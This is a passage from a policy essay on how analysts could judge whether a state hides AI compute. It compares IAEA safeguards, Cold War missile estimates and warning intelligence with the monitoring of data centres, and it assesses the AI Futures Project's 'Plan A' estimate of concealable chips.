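El Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم* (2026) reports that for 2025 the IAEA drew the broader conclusion for 75 of the 182 states with comprehensive agreements, the same number as for 2024. Of those 182 states, 138 also had additional protocols. For the other 63 states with protocols, the IAEA could conclude only that declared material remained in peaceful use, because it was still evaluating whether there was anything undeclared. It drew the same limited conclusion for 32 states without a protocol.

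The IAEA drew no conclusion for 11 more states, which have few or no nuclear activities and still use an old version of an agreement that exempts them from most checks. It explained in 2025 that it can no longer draw a conclusion for these states because the old version limits its verification. Most of them almost certainly have no weapons programme, but the IAEA declines to present a low prior probability as the result of a search. An agency that reports on hidden clusters should do the same.

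### Criticisms of the broader conclusion

The IAEA doesn't publish the probability that it would detect a hidden plant, so readers can't tell how much the finding adds to what they already believed about a state. A centrifuge plant that makes enough uranium for one bomb a year can fit in an ordinary industrial building and draws well under a megawatt, far less than a 100,000 H100e cluster. The IAEA also has modest resources. In 2025 it carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, collected nearly 1,000 samples and acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). That is about 15 images per state, enough to watch known or suspected sites but not to search whole countries.

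Baker notes that the IAEA depends on tips from national intelligence agencies. Russia and some other states have objected that this information may be biased and that it gives the agency's evaluators too much room for subjective judgement. They have a point, since Western agencies wrongly believed in 2003 that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. But without outside information, the IAEA would be closer to where it was in Iraq in the 1980s, when it checked only what the state had declared.

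The states that cause the most concern can also refuse access. In June 2026, France, Germany, Britain and the United States said Iran had not let inspectors into its most sensitive sites for a year, and that the IAEA could draw no conclusion for 2025 about material including 440 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60% (FCDO's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026)). That uranium contains up to about 264 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. In September 2026 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said inspectors had done no fieldwork in Iran for over six months apart from one visit to the Bushehr power station, according to Dünya's *UAEA'dan İran uyarısı* (2026).

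In Fakti.bg's *No nuclear weapons found in Iran*, Grossi says there is no evidence that Iran is building a bomb, but also that the IAEA cannot confirm that the programme is entirely peaceful. According to the IAEA, he told its board that the agency could not give that assurance until Iran helped resolve the open questions. He makes both statements because inspectors with so little access would find little whether or not Iran was building a bomb. American agencies would have been right about Iraq in October 2002 if they had written about it this way.

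### What nuclear verification suggests about AI

Baker makes the most detailed published comparison between nuclear and AI verification. He finds that the strongest verification systems for non-proliferation, arms limits and test bans have each had no known major failure. He argues that, if governments prepare, AI treaties would pose problems that nuclear inspectors have managed before. Governments would need affordable ways to check what chips are doing without exposing secrets, and an initial inspection system that they could quickly strengthen. By his rough calculations, inspecting data centres would cost about as much as states already accept for nuclear inspections, or less.

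He counts at most a few known attempts at serious violations under these systems, all of which were detected, so the record of success is short. If there were three attempts and all were detected, the true detection probability could still be as low as 37% (the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). His optimism also applies to states that accept inspectors and perhaps special mechanisms on their chips, so it provides little support for one government's judgements about another from outside.

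Some of the agreements he covers did work without inspectors. In the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union checked limits on missiles with national technical means, a state's own tools for watching another state without its help, such as satellites and signals interception. This worked because the agreements mostly limited launchers, such as silos and submarine tubes, which satellites could count, and did not limit missiles in storage. An early AI agreement could similarly limit large running clusters, which satellites can detect, and leave stored chips for a later agreement with inspectors. The parties would have to accept that a state might build up a large stockpile in the meantime.

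### Whether the conditions for success hold for AI compute

The four cases don't show how often judgements of absence fail, because they are famous for large errors or high stakes. Officials must often have judged correctly that a country had no secret programme, but commissions don't investigate correct judgements that went unnoticed. Some wrong judgements of absence may be missing too, because historians don't know about programmes that states have hidden successfully.

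The IAEA's yearly conclusions are a less selective sample, but they don't give a failure rate for searches either. If one in a hundred of the states it clears had a secret programme, the IAEA would be right 99% of the time even if its search detected nothing. The cases are more useful for comparing the conditions in which judgements held with those in which they failed.

In 1961 analysts knew what they were looking for and that it had to be large. This is partly true for running AI clusters, which need a lot of power and cooling, but not at all for stockpiled chips. Analysts can study open data centres to learn what a cluster looks like, much as their predecessors studied the Tyuratam test range. But the test range was a closer guide, because the Soviets built their missile field sites to nearly the same plan as the test pads. Iraq, by contrast, deliberately made its enrichment plants at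 Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat look different from each other, although they had the same purpose.

Missile analysts could also concentrate on a small part of the country. Data centres need a strong power supply, but eastern China has a dense grid and many heavy users of electricity, so this requirement doesn't produce a comparable shortlist of sites. Searching everywhere is slow. Stanford HAI's *Thermal Satellite Imagery for the Detection and Monitoring of Nuclear Weapons* (2024) says a human analyst can review only about 100 square kilometres of high-resolution imagery, apparently per day. At that rate, one pass over mainland China would take 96,000 working days, or a year's work for about 400 analysts. Software that flags new buildings could greatly reduce this.

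The missile search could miss most complexes and still detect a dangerous force, because such a force needed many of them. A single hidden cluster gives analysts only one site to find. If each site has a 25% chance of being found, the search misses a lone cluster three times out of four. For a buildup of 1.5 million H100e across fifteen sites of 100,000 each, the chance of missing every site is only 1.3%, provided that the sites don't share a cover story. Analysts can therefore be more confident that there is no buildup of that size across many sites than that there is no single cluster of 100,000 H100e.

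Probably the biggest difference from the missile gap is that AI clusters have civilian uses. An ICBM complex has none, so analysts who recognised one also knew its purpose. A secret AI cluster can be hidden among China's 250 or more AI data centres, much as Biopreparat, the Soviet bioweapons programme, could hide among real medical institutes. Analysts might see the cluster, measure its power correctly and still list it as an ordinary company's site.

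The missile judgement also drew on sources that were unlikely to fail together. A disguised launch site could have escaped notice in satellite images, but the disguise would not have affected Penkovsky's documents or the record of test flights. The public sources on AI compute are much weaker. The chip ledger is too imprecise to reveal 100,000 H100e, and trade records miss most smuggling. It is not publicly known whether intelligence services have a source like Penkovsky inside China's AI projects.

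Governments also differ in whether they want rivals to overestimate or underestimate them. Khrushchev exaggerated his missile force, so better evidence mostly lowered the estimates. A government with a covert project would want others to underestimate it, but it might exaggerate to deter rivals or attract investment. Saddam Hussein, for example, was apparently willing to let Iran believe he still had weapons of mass destruction. Analysts therefore shouldn't assume that every boast is false or that every denial is a cover-up.

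Analysts fully control one condition, which is how they treat a search that finds nothing. In September 1961 the agencies stated how much of the likely area they had covered, and they cut their estimate when the images showed few sites. In 2003 American agencies had not agreed on any result that would make them lower theirs. An agency that suspects a hidden cluster at a particular site could avoid this by writing down, before it orders new images or recruits a source, how far it will lower its estimate if they reveal nothing.

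## How watching for AI compute differs from watching for armies

Analysts who warn of attacks list in advance the activities that might precede one. American analysts began making such lists in the late 1940s, according to *Warning Intelligence*, the standard account by Cynthia Grabo, who did this work for the US Department of Defense for 30 years. Each item on a list is an indicator, and evidence that it is happening is an indication. For example, calling up reservists is an indicator, and a report that reservists in one district have received call-up papers is an indication.

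The lists cover what an army needs to do in order to fight, such as mobilising, leaving its home bases, bringing supplies forward, requisitioning transport and tightening security. These signs mean little without a baseline of normal activity, because armies do some of the same things when they train. Grabo notes that a specialist in an obscure subject may be the first to notice trouble, since only the specialist knows what is normal.

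The best evidence that no attack is coming is the absence of steps that an army can't skip. Few political steps are essential in this way. Japan avoided any that might have pointed to Pearl Harbor, so quiet diplomacy is weak evidence of peace. But an armoured division can't advance far without fuel and ammunition near the front. If analysts would have seen these supplies arrive but haven't, an attack within days is unlikely. The evidence is much stronger when there are many such steps. If there are five, and analysts have an independent 50% chance of noticing each, the chance that they miss all five is about 3%.

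*Warning of War in Europe*, a declassified CIA estimate, says that American agencies had never seen the Soviet Union and its allies prepare for war with NATO, but were confident that they would soon detect many indicators because the preparations would be so large. They may have been a little overconfident. According to Grabo (1972), in *A Handbook of Warning Intelligence*, most estimates of the Chinese force that gathered in Manchuria in 1950 put it at half its actual size or less. She adds that analysts often had no good evidence about supplies and assumed the supplies had moved with the troops.

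### Three buildups that outsiders saw

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. The American daily briefing from the day before, quoted in Tablet magazine, described Egypt's exercises as larger and more realistic than earlier ones but concluded that they "do not appear to be preparations for an offensive against Israel". This was easier to believe because Egypt had held exercises before, and Israel had gone on alert that spring for an attack that never came.

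Penney's *Intelligence and the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (2012) reports that a December 1973 review by several American agencies called the intelligence "plentiful, ominous, and often accurate", but analysts misinterpreted it. CIA's *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (2013) explains that they thought the Arab armies were too weak to attack, and did not explore whether leaders might risk losing a war for political gain. Anyone who held that view could interpret the troop buildup as an exercise.

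Some people read the signs correctly. Keeley (2023), in *NSA Was Right*, argues that the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, was certain of Egypt's plans. The National Security Archive recounts that a State Department paper had also predicted war, and that the review called it a "case of wisdom lost". Grabo says that the minority has more often than not been right in warning failures, but this is of limited use because a warning failure is by definition a case in which the prevailing view was wrong.

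In the spring of 2021, Russia gathered about 100,000 troops near Ukraine, then announced that they were going home, though much of their equipment stayed. It began a second buildup that autumn and again said the troops were there for exercises. The US government released commercial satellite images of the troops to convince European leaders that an invasion was coming. According to FlightGlobal, it could not have published images from its spy satellites without risking their secrets. US officials also said that Russia had moved blood supplies towards the border. Donated red cells keep for only about six weeks, so an army has little reason to stock them for an exercise.

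Russia invaded on 24 February 2022. France's military chief later said that his country's intelligence services had expected the cost of conquering Ukraine to deter Moscow. As in 1973, the dispute was about intentions, and the sceptics reasoned that attacking would be foolish.

The third case is the American buildup before the strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026. MizarVision, a Chinese company that uses AI to analyse other firms' satellite images, posted pictures of the buildup on social media. On 26 February its pictures showed two aircraft carriers, one apparently meeting a supply ship. On 27 February it reported eleven F-22 fighters at Israel's Ovda air base, seven parked and four on the runway, and a steady flow of transport planes bringing supplies.

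These were useful signs that the United States could soon strike, but they didn't show whether it would. MizarVision's account first posted on 24 February, so its followers had no baseline from the company. They also had to trust its labels, some of which are questionable according to *How Chinese satellites have boosted Iran’s war effort*, an Economist article syndicated in Hindustan Times.

### Comparing armies with compute

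New construction adds AI compute, while retasking changes what existing compute is used for. The two look very different to someone used to watching armies.

| | Army preparing to attack | New AI cluster | Retasked data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian purpose | None, but it may pass for an exercise | Plausible | Real until the switch |
| What must move | Troops, fuel, ammunition | Building materials, then servers | Data and software |
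| Usual time needed | Days to months | 18–30 months | Hours to days |
| Appearance when idle | Parked vehicles that analysts can count | A building with still fans | The same building, using less power |
| Use of foreign sites | With the host government's consent | By renting | By renting |
| Final step | An attack that everyone notices | A computation that few people notice | A computation that few people notice |

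Grabo argues that when a country suddenly masses far more troops than it needs for defence, it probably intends to use them, or at least expects that it will have to. This argument doesn't work for data centres, because a company that wants ten times as much compute as last year may simply expect more customers. There is therefore no obvious amount of compute above which a civilian explanation fails.

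Basing forces abroad is less useful for evading monitoring than renting compute abroad. MizarVision photographed American fighters and tankers on Diego Garcia, an island base that the United States leases from Britain, and Britain refused to let the United States use the base for the strikes on Iran until 1 March. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent computing power abroad equivalent to about a million H100 chips. A foreign provider can also cut off a customer, and it knows more about how the customer uses the chips than a satellite could reveal. But the provider has to know who the customer is, and a government could rent through an ordinary company.

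The difference in the last row affects how well analysts can learn from mistakes. In 1973 everyone knew within hours that the warning had failed, and the agencies had reviewed the failure by December. If a government secretly trains a model and never releases it, the analysts who missed the run may never find out. It is also hard to show that an alarm was false, because there is no date after which it is clear that a secret training run did not happen.

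### Retasking leaves almost nothing to see

Operators retask a data centre by clearing other work off some of the chips, loading the training data and code, and starting the run. Delivering the data can take far less transport than supplying an army division with fuel, which requires a convoy. For example, 30 trillion tokens (word fragments) of training text, at four bytes each, take up 120 terabytes and fit on six 20-terabyte hard drives.

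The run can still be large. If a well-run training job achieves 40% of the H100's rated 16-bit speed, 100,000 H100e would in 30 days perform

$$10^5 \times 0.4 \times 9.89 \times 10^{14} \times 2.6 \times 10^{6} \approx 10^{26}$$

calculations. This is ten times the amount above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the owner would forgo about $144 million, which a government could easily make up. Grabo treats urgent military preparations as a sign of commitment partly because they are so disruptive. Retasking disrupts far less, so even a government that is only half decided might do it.

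Comparing activity with a normal baseline does not help either, because many large data centres already train models, and a secret run needs the same chips, cooling and power as a lawful one. Analysts would face a similar problem if an army exercised at full strength on the border all year and they had to tell from outside when an exercise had become a real operation.

If the owner diverts chips that were in use, someone loses the use of them, and customers may complain about delays or cancelled contracts. Diverting idle chips avoids complaints, but the site then draws more power and releases more heat. A 110 MW site that goes from 60% to 80% of capacity draws an extra 22 MW. Analysts might notice the change if they had been measuring the site regularly, but a new commercial customer would have the same effect. Idle capacity doesn't seem scarce in China, where many data centres reportedly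 stand unused.

Ruling out a hidden cluster gives only limited reassurance about secret training runs, because a rival could use a retasked data centre instead. An analyst might think there is a 10% chance that a rival is carrying out such a run, with 4% for a hidden cluster and 6% for a retasked data centre. If a search with an 80% chance of detecting a hidden cluster finds nothing, the probability of a run in a hidden cluster falls to 0.8%, but the probability of a run at a retasked site rises to 6.2%, so the total is still 7%. Even a perfect search for hidden clusters would leave the total above 6%.

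Better searches may also lead a rival government that wants a secret run to use a known data centre, because a hidden cluster is more likely to be found. An analyst who takes this into account might split the original 10% into 1% for a hidden cluster and 9% for a known data centre. The same empty search would then lower the total only to 9.3%.

Knowing where the data centres are still helps, because it lets observers estimate the most that retasking could achieve. The largest of the three Chinese sites that Epoch AI describes in detail has 123,000 H100e. If that were the largest in the country, no secret run at a single Chinese site could use more. Z.ai's reported 1 GW site would raise the limit to around 400,000 H100e once it was full of Huawei chips. If developers can spread training over distant sites, the limit rises to the total for all known sites, plus whatever the rival could rent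 abroad.

Analysts could also look for indicators like those on Grabo's lists, such as new guards, a site that disconnects from the internet, or well-known researchers who stop publishing. Each could have an innocent explanation, and a careful government could avoid most of them. Grabo recommends keeping a chronology of indications of every kind, including unexplained anomalies. If a data centre ended its customers' contracts in March and hired guards in April, and several of its engineers stopped attending conferences in May, the sequence would be more suspicious than any one of these events. It would justify trying to recruit a source there, but the absence of such a sequence would be poor evidence that no run took place. Getting much better evidence would require monitoring the computation inside the data centre, which needs its owner's cooperation.

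### New gigawatt sites are easier to watch than troops

The analyst's task is much easier with new construction. A site with 1 GW of facility power can hold roughly 600,000 to 900,000 H100e at the American ratios used earlier. It takes many months to build, and its halls and substation cannot be moved. The chips are portable, since 100,000 H100s in eight-chip servers weigh about 1,600 tonnes, or some 80 lorry loads. But they would need another building with enough power at their destination.

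Once analysts have identified a data centre, they can check the same coordinates for years, whereas they have to find an aircraft carrier again every day because it moves. To follow the USS Abraham Lincoln, for example, MizarVision combined satellite images with the flight path of a patrol plane that it suspected was protecting the ship.

Analysts also get many chances to identify a compute site while it is being built. If each search has a 30% chance of recognising the site, six searches over 18 months have an 88% chance of recognising it at least once. Troops who gather for two weeks may be there for only one search. The 88% figure assumes that the searches are independent, so it is too high if a disguise that works once would work every time. Even so, builders have to keep up the disguise through every stage of construction, while an army may need its cover story for only a few days.

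Grabo distinguishes tactical warning, when forces are already moving, from strategic warning, which comes early enough for leaders to act. Analysts who recognise a data centre at the earthworks stage can give more than a year of strategic warning. Even with a good view of an army, they may have only days of warning, and they will often get the date wrong. Hitler repeatedly postponed his attack on Western Europe, and after the false alarms the French and Dutch failed to alert their forces before he attacked on 10 May 1940. Data centres also run late. Khazna's site in Ajman slipped by more than a year, but anyone with a recent image could see that it wasn't finished.

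Michael Dahm, a former US naval intelligence officer, describes a method that works well for aircraft: an analyst identifies the planes in one sharp image, then uses cheaper, blurrier images to count them as dots as they come and go. Blurry images also work for data centre construction, but once the roof is on, the analyst has nothing to count, and the advantage over watching troops mostly disappears.

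### When the images stop

Most outsiders who watch armies or data centres depend on commercial satellite images, and they can lose access abruptly. Planet Labs, an American company, has more than 200 satellites that together can photograph most of the world's land every day. CJR's *Blind Spots* (2026), a journalism review article, describes how the company cut off access to its images of the Middle East during the Iran war. On 6 March Planet began delaying new images of the Gulf states and nearby conflict zones by four days. *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay* (Arana, 2026) reports that it extended the delay to two weeks on 10 March, when its main American competitor, Vantor, was also delaying or blocking images. Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters that on 4 April Planet said it would withhold images of Iran and the conflict region indefinitely, because the US government had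 asked all providers to do so.

CJR dates the start of the blackout to 8 March because Planet applied it retroactively. The blackout was still in place when the article appeared on 11 May, though Planet made exceptions case by case. Vantor said that it had received no explicit request from Washington and was following its own long-standing policies.

The US government can order American satellite companies to withhold images under the terms of their licences, a power known as shutter control, but it has never formally done so. In 2001 the Pentagon instead bought all the available imaging time on the only commercial satellite that could take sharp pictures of Afghanistan, and in 2026 a request was enough. Planet said it had imposed the earlier delays to stop enemies from using the images to choose targets. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, told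 CJR that a two-week delay would solve that problem, which is persuasive. He also suggested, though he called it a guess, that embarrassing revelations had prompted the indefinite hold.

Even the two-week delay would have made MizarVision's warning useless, because the warning came a day before the strikes. The same delay would do little harm to an analyst who follows construction over 18 months. The indefinite hold is a bigger problem for that analyst. The March restrictions covered the Gulf states, where Khazna is building its Ajman site and other companies plan large AI data centres. An early March image of a finished but empty hall there would have been little use by June.

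Journalists filled part of the gap with images from Europe's free Sentinel satellites and sharper ones bought from Airbus. The Washington Post checked satellite images released by Iran against European images and older ones from Planet. It counted 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment that had been damaged or destroyed at 15 American military sites. But in the older Planet images, the reporters also found ten damaged or destroyed structures that Iran's images had not captured. Images that an interested party chooses to publish can therefore help confirm that something exists, but they are poor evidence that nothing else does.

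Chinese satellites are a more powerful substitute in principle. The Economist counts more than 640 Chinese remote-sensing satellites in orbit, and the sharpest commercial ones match Vantor's. China therefore doesn't need American permission to watch American data centres. Smaller states can also get around American restrictions. Iran's Revolutionary Guards allegedly bought a Chinese-built satellite for $36 million in 2024, according to The Wire China. Western researchers have more trouble getting Chinese images. Some told The Economist they were wary of paying firms with possible military ties, and others said Chinese providers ignored their requests. Dahm is fairly confident that these firms do nothing against the Communist Party's wishes, so they are unlikely to provide pictures of a secret Chinese data centre.

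Governments with their own satellites could see the Middle East throughout, but people who might have checked official claims lost their view, and many of them had relied on the same company. If a government announced during a crisis that a rival did or did not have a hidden cluster, outsiders might be unable to test the claim when it mattered most. Buying images from suppliers in several countries would reduce this risk, as would taking images of every large site before a crisis.

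## Estimates of how much compute a state could hide

A covert project stays hidden only if every source misses it. Suppose, for illustration, that satellite images have a 60% chance of revealing a particular project, electricity and equipment data 40%, human sources 50%, and chip and trade records 50%. If the four are independent, the chance that all of them miss it is

$$(1-0.6)(1-0.4)(1-0.5)(1-0.5) = 0.06$$

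Together, these sources detect the project 94% of the time, though none is reliable alone. An analyst who started with a 10% probability that the project exists should lower it to about 0.7% if no source detects it.

### When one cover story defeats every source

The 0.7% is right only if the sources fail for unrelated reasons. A government could put the project inside the campus of a real cloud company. Satellite images would then show an ordinary data centre, the grid operator would expect the load, most of the staff would think they were serving customers, and the company's accounts would explain the chips. Suppose there is a 20% chance of such a common-cause failure, which blinds all four sources at once. The chance that they all miss the project becomes

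$$0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.06 = 0.248$$

or about 25%. The analyst who started at 10% now ends at 2.7%, four times as high as before.

| Assumption | Chance that every source misses | From a prior of 10% | From a prior of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four independent sources | 6% | 0.7% | 5.7% |
| 20% chance that a cover story blinds all four | 25% | 2.7% | 20% |
| The same, with a fifth source that finds 50% | 22% | 2.4% | 18% |
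| Only a 10% chance that a cover story blinds all four | 15% | 1.7% | 13% |
| 20% chance that a cover story blinds images and power data only | 10% | 1.1% | 8.9% |

A fifth source adds little if the same cover story would fool it. However many such sources the analyst adds, the chance of a miss can't fall below 20%, so they can't lower a 10% prior below 2.2%. Halving the chance of a shared failure helps more, and sources that the cover story doesn't affect help most. In the case of the cloud company, such a source might be an engineer who works on the secret runs and knows who ordered them.

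The 50% for chip and trade records is generous for a project of 100,000 H100e, because the error in the chip ledger is probably larger than the project itself. But lowering it to 5% raises the 2.7% only to 3.1%, so in this example an analyst would gain more from thinking up and testing cover stories than from slightly improving the estimate of Huawei's production.

One source can also make another more effective. If an odd order for optical transceivers leads an analyst to buy high-resolution images of the buyer's warehouse, the images are more likely to reveal a cluster than they would be in a blind search. Multiplying the separate chances of a miss then overstates the chance that the combined search misses the cluster. Nobody has measured either kind of dependence for AI compute, so analysts should give a range for the combined result and say how likely they think a shared failure is.

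### The AI Futures Project's estimate

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI progress, has tried to estimate how many chips China could hide from a determined search. The estimate appears in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a policy proposal written as a story and published in July 2026. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan aims to delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) until 2040. The United States and China would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, locate existing ones, and move nearly all of them into data centres that both sides can audit.

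The project's supplement on covert projects, as quoted by a reader in an online discussion, estimates that China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute by the start of the deal "without the US getting unambiguous evidence of violation". This range is an 80% interval. Readers also report a median of 1.5 million H100e, which is before accounting for detection, according to a reply apparently from the team. In one branch of the story, the covert project has about 500,000 H100e, while the world has some 200 million at the start of 2029.

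The table converts these figures into shares. It uses a world total of 200 million H100e and a Chinese share of 8% before the deal, the figure in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique of the proposal. China would then have 16 million H100e.

| Hidden compute | Share of the world's | Equivalent share of China's |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 H100e (low end) | 0.1% | 1.3% |
| 500,000 H100e (the story) | 0.25% | 3% |
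| 1.5 million H100e (median) | 0.75% | 9% |
| 2.8 million H100e (high end) | 1.4% | 17.5% |

(These shares are rough because the interval refers to the start of the deal, when the world total may be higher. If it were 400 million, the median would be under 0.4%.)

Even the low end is twice the size of the 100,000 H100e cluster used in most of the earlier examples. The forecasters can still call these amounts small because they expect the rest of the world to have far more compute by 2029.

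The estimate assumes that the United States carries out Plan A's policies competently, that China runs its diversion competently, and that China starts one year before the deal. China could presumably hide more if it started earlier, and it would hide less if its smugglers were clumsy. The estimate also depends on the standard of "unambiguous evidence", since American analysts might strongly suspect a project for years without being able to prove it. The forecasters had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

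The estimate is therefore a poor guide to what China could hide today, when American inspectors have no access to Chinese data centres or to Huawei's sales records. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025. That is about 3% of the 20.2 million that Koopmanschap and Barten count worldwide, and more than twice the 1.4% at the top of the AI Futures interval. Most of those chips are probably in commercial data centres, so they are not necessarily hidden. Still, the comparison suggests that 1.4% would be too low a limit on what a state could acquire when no agreement is in force.

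As the world's stock of compute grows, chips diverted earlier become a smaller share of it. The same 660,000 H100e would be only 0.3% of a stock of 200 million. To keep a constant share of the world's compute hidden, a state has to keep diverting new chips, which gives the other side more chances to catch it.

### What the 98.5% is a share of

People often quote Plan A's success rate as 98.5%. The figure appears in two forms in Alexander (2026), *Introducing Plan A*, an essay by a blogger who wrote some of the proposal's text. He first says the forecasters expect to track down 98.5% of existing chips, and later that the United States could be confident that at least 98.5% of China's chips are in audited data centres.

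The missing 1.5% would be 3 million H100e if it is a share of the world's 200 million, but 240,000 if it is a share of China's 16 million. The 98.5% is most likely a share of the world's chips, because the upper end of the quoted interval is 1.4% of the world's compute, which leaves 98.6%. On that reading, 98.5% is a pessimistic figure, at the edge of the interval.

If so, the statement about China's chips is wrong. At that edge, the hidden chips would equal about a sixth of all the compute China had before the deal, and the United States could account for only about 82% of China's compute. Even at the median, it could account for only about 91%. If China had acquired the hidden chips in addition to its known 8%, these shares would be slightly higher, at 85% and 91%. An American official who was told that the United States could account for 98.5% of China's chips would be far too confident.

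Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, head of the AI Futures Project, write that about 99% of AI-relevant compute sits in large data centres that countries could declare. This figure describes where the chips are, and countries would not necessarily declare them. A commenter on the project's announcement quotes a goal of "99.99% confidence that 99.9% of the compute was verified". That goal presumably covers only compute inside declared sites, since otherwise it would contradict an estimate that up to 1.4% could be hidden.

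### How much the hidden share could do

According to Alexander, the forecasters calculated that a project with the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. According to a comment apparently from the team, posted under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a covert project would have about 30 times less compute than the leading developers had before the deal, and about a 10% chance of building AI as good as the top human experts before 2040 without being detected. The comment also gives about a 50% chance that the deal collapses or badly degrades by then.

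A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement asked why a covert project would need more than ten years to do what an open race would do in about one. The reply was that progress depends heavily on compute. About half of the 200 million H100e would go to AI research, 200 times the 500,000 in the story.

This answer is convincing only if algorithms don't improve quickly. If a better method needed only a tenth of the compute, 500,000 H100e could do work that used to take 5 million, so interpreting a limit on hidden H100e requires a judgement about how fast algorithms will improve. Plan A would also make developers publish their research, so a covert project could read about most new methods. The forecasters therefore want progress to come mainly from building more chips, because published algorithms spread to hidden projects and monitored chips don't. Forethought accepts this argument but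 thinks developers could reduce the leak with better security and with methods that work only on very large clusters.

Hidden chips also wear out. One commenter on the announcement believes that most chips in use break after about five years, which would hurt a project that can't replace them. If a fifth failed each year, 1.5 million H100e would shrink to about 160,000 in ten years. The project could slow this decline by storing some chips as spares, but it would then start with less compute. Other commenters expect hidden compute to shrink because guards talk, leaders change, and officials are tempted to sell.

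The same commenter guesses that espionage would be over 70% likely to expose a covert project. He gave no data, and he was discussing a stricter world in which governments had dismantled the chip industry. If the 70% is spread over ten years, the chance of exposure is about 11% a year, and a secret would have about a 16% chance of lasting fifteen years, as Biopreparat's did. Biopreparat's long secrecy doesn't refute the guess, because Western agencies had no inspectors in the Soviet Union, but it is a reason not to rely on it.

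The AI Futures Project also expects investigators to find covert projects after they start. In its scenario, governments are very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists, partly because they have reliable lie detectors. One of the forecasters thinks there is about a two-thirds chance that a world like this would have such lie detectors. Without them, the team is less sure but still thinks investigators would very likely find a project of 500,000 H100e. An official in 2029 could not rely on lie detectors or on investigators finding such a project.

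### Evidence that nobody can agree on

Plan A relies on a threat to destroy computers. Each side's data centres would be located where the other could quickly disable them, and a state that caught its rival cheating would disable the rival's. Forethought doubts that a government would carry out the threat, since its own data centres would be destroyed in return, along with most of the modern economy.

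Forethought is also more worried about declared data centres than about hidden ones. In Plan A, the world's compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project assumes that ten times more compute makes a runaway burst of AI progress about five times faster. Such a burst would be about 25 times faster in 2033 and 600 times faster in 2040. A state that secretly retasked its declared computers might complete one within days, before anyone detected it or decided what to do. If Forethought is right, most of the danger is at declared sites, which the 0.1–1.4% estimate does not cover.

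The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes between governments before they lead to destruction. It adds that radar can show whether a missile is in the air, whereas experts would have to argue about whether an AI violation had happened. One of the proposal's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design. This is a fair answer to the complaint about procedure, but it doesn't make the evidence clearer. If Washington acted only on unambiguous evidence, China could hide the estimated amounts of compute. Acting on weaker evidence would reduce those amounts, but Washington would sometimes make false accusations about legitimate data centres, and a few such mistakes might end the deal.

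The estimate also assumes that Plan A, or something like it, happens. Rodriguez and Cox report that the authors give this a 5–20% chance.

### What an agreement would add

Wasil and colleagues sort ten verification methods by how much the monitored state has to accept. Satellites, power monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence and whistleblowers need little or no permission. Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers need the state to grant access. The third group needs special chips that report their location or what they are computing. Most methods in the first group are better at finding an unauthorised data centre than at showing what a known one is training. The main reasons to negotiate are to learn what is being computed and to count chips accurately.

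Scher and Thiergart put the chip supply chain first. Inspectors in a few factories could count each new chip before anyone could hide it, which would cover stockpiles as well as clusters. But inspectors who arrive in 2029 can't count chips that left the factory in 2027, so counting the existing stock would depend on old sales records and the owners' declarations. Plan A claims that neither side would have to trust the other, but Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that both would still have to trust the first declaration. He is right, though the first declaration becomes less important as compute grows. If the world's stock grew fivefold each year, roughly the rate in the story for the early 2030s, chips that made up 1.4% of it at the start would make up 0.06% two years later.

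Access would also make satellite images more useful. In the earlier example of a two-stage search, a program flagged 90% of new data centres, but analysts recognised so few of the disguised ones that the detection probability was only 18%. If inspectors could instead enter all of the roughly 1,000 flagged buildings, and would recognise a cluster 95% of the time, the detection probability would rise to about 86%. A thousand visits is plausible, since it is about a third of what the IAEA manages in a year. The program would still miss clusters in converted factories and old tunnels. The host government could also delay the inspectors, although refusing them entry to one building after letting them into the rest would itself be evidence that it was hiding something.

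The most thorough proposal for detecting retasking is by Baker and colleagues. They describe six largely independent layers for checking AI work that uses thousands of chips. One is security features built into the chips, two are monitoring devices that inspectors attach to them, and three depend on people, such as whistleblower programmes. Outside observers can't tell whether servers are training a large model or answering customers' questions, but a device that records the traffic between the servers could help show which they are doing.

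The several layers are meant to guard against common-cause failure. A state that had secretly altered its chips would still have to defeat devices that someone else built and deceive its own engineers. The layers are not fully independent, since one government controls the building, hires the staff and may know how all the equipment works. Baker and colleagues say that many of the technologies don't yet exist or still need testing against a determined opponent. The layers that attach to chips also don't work for chips that inspectors don't know about.

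In the earlier example, an agreement would mostly reduce the risk of a shared failure, because a cover story that depends on nobody looking inside a cloud company is much weaker if inspectors can look inside. If access lowered the chance of a shared failure from 20% to 5%, and the four sources were otherwise unchanged, they would all miss the project about 11% of the time. The 10% prior would then fall to 1.2% instead of 2.7%.

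Alexander and Friedman disagree about how soon this monitoring could work. Alexander expects the technology to take one to two years. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the first hardware would cost under $10 billion and that monitoring would add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. Friedman replies that, by the project's own assessment, core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring has not started or is behind schedule, while the story has worldwide enforcement running in about three years. The disagreement is partly about different milestones, since a prototype could be ready in two years without being installed on 99% of the world's AI compute. Friedman would start with narrower steps, such as managed visits to declared civilian clusters. Analysts would learn less about hidden clusters this way, but inspectors would learn how well their methods work.

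### Training spread over many sites

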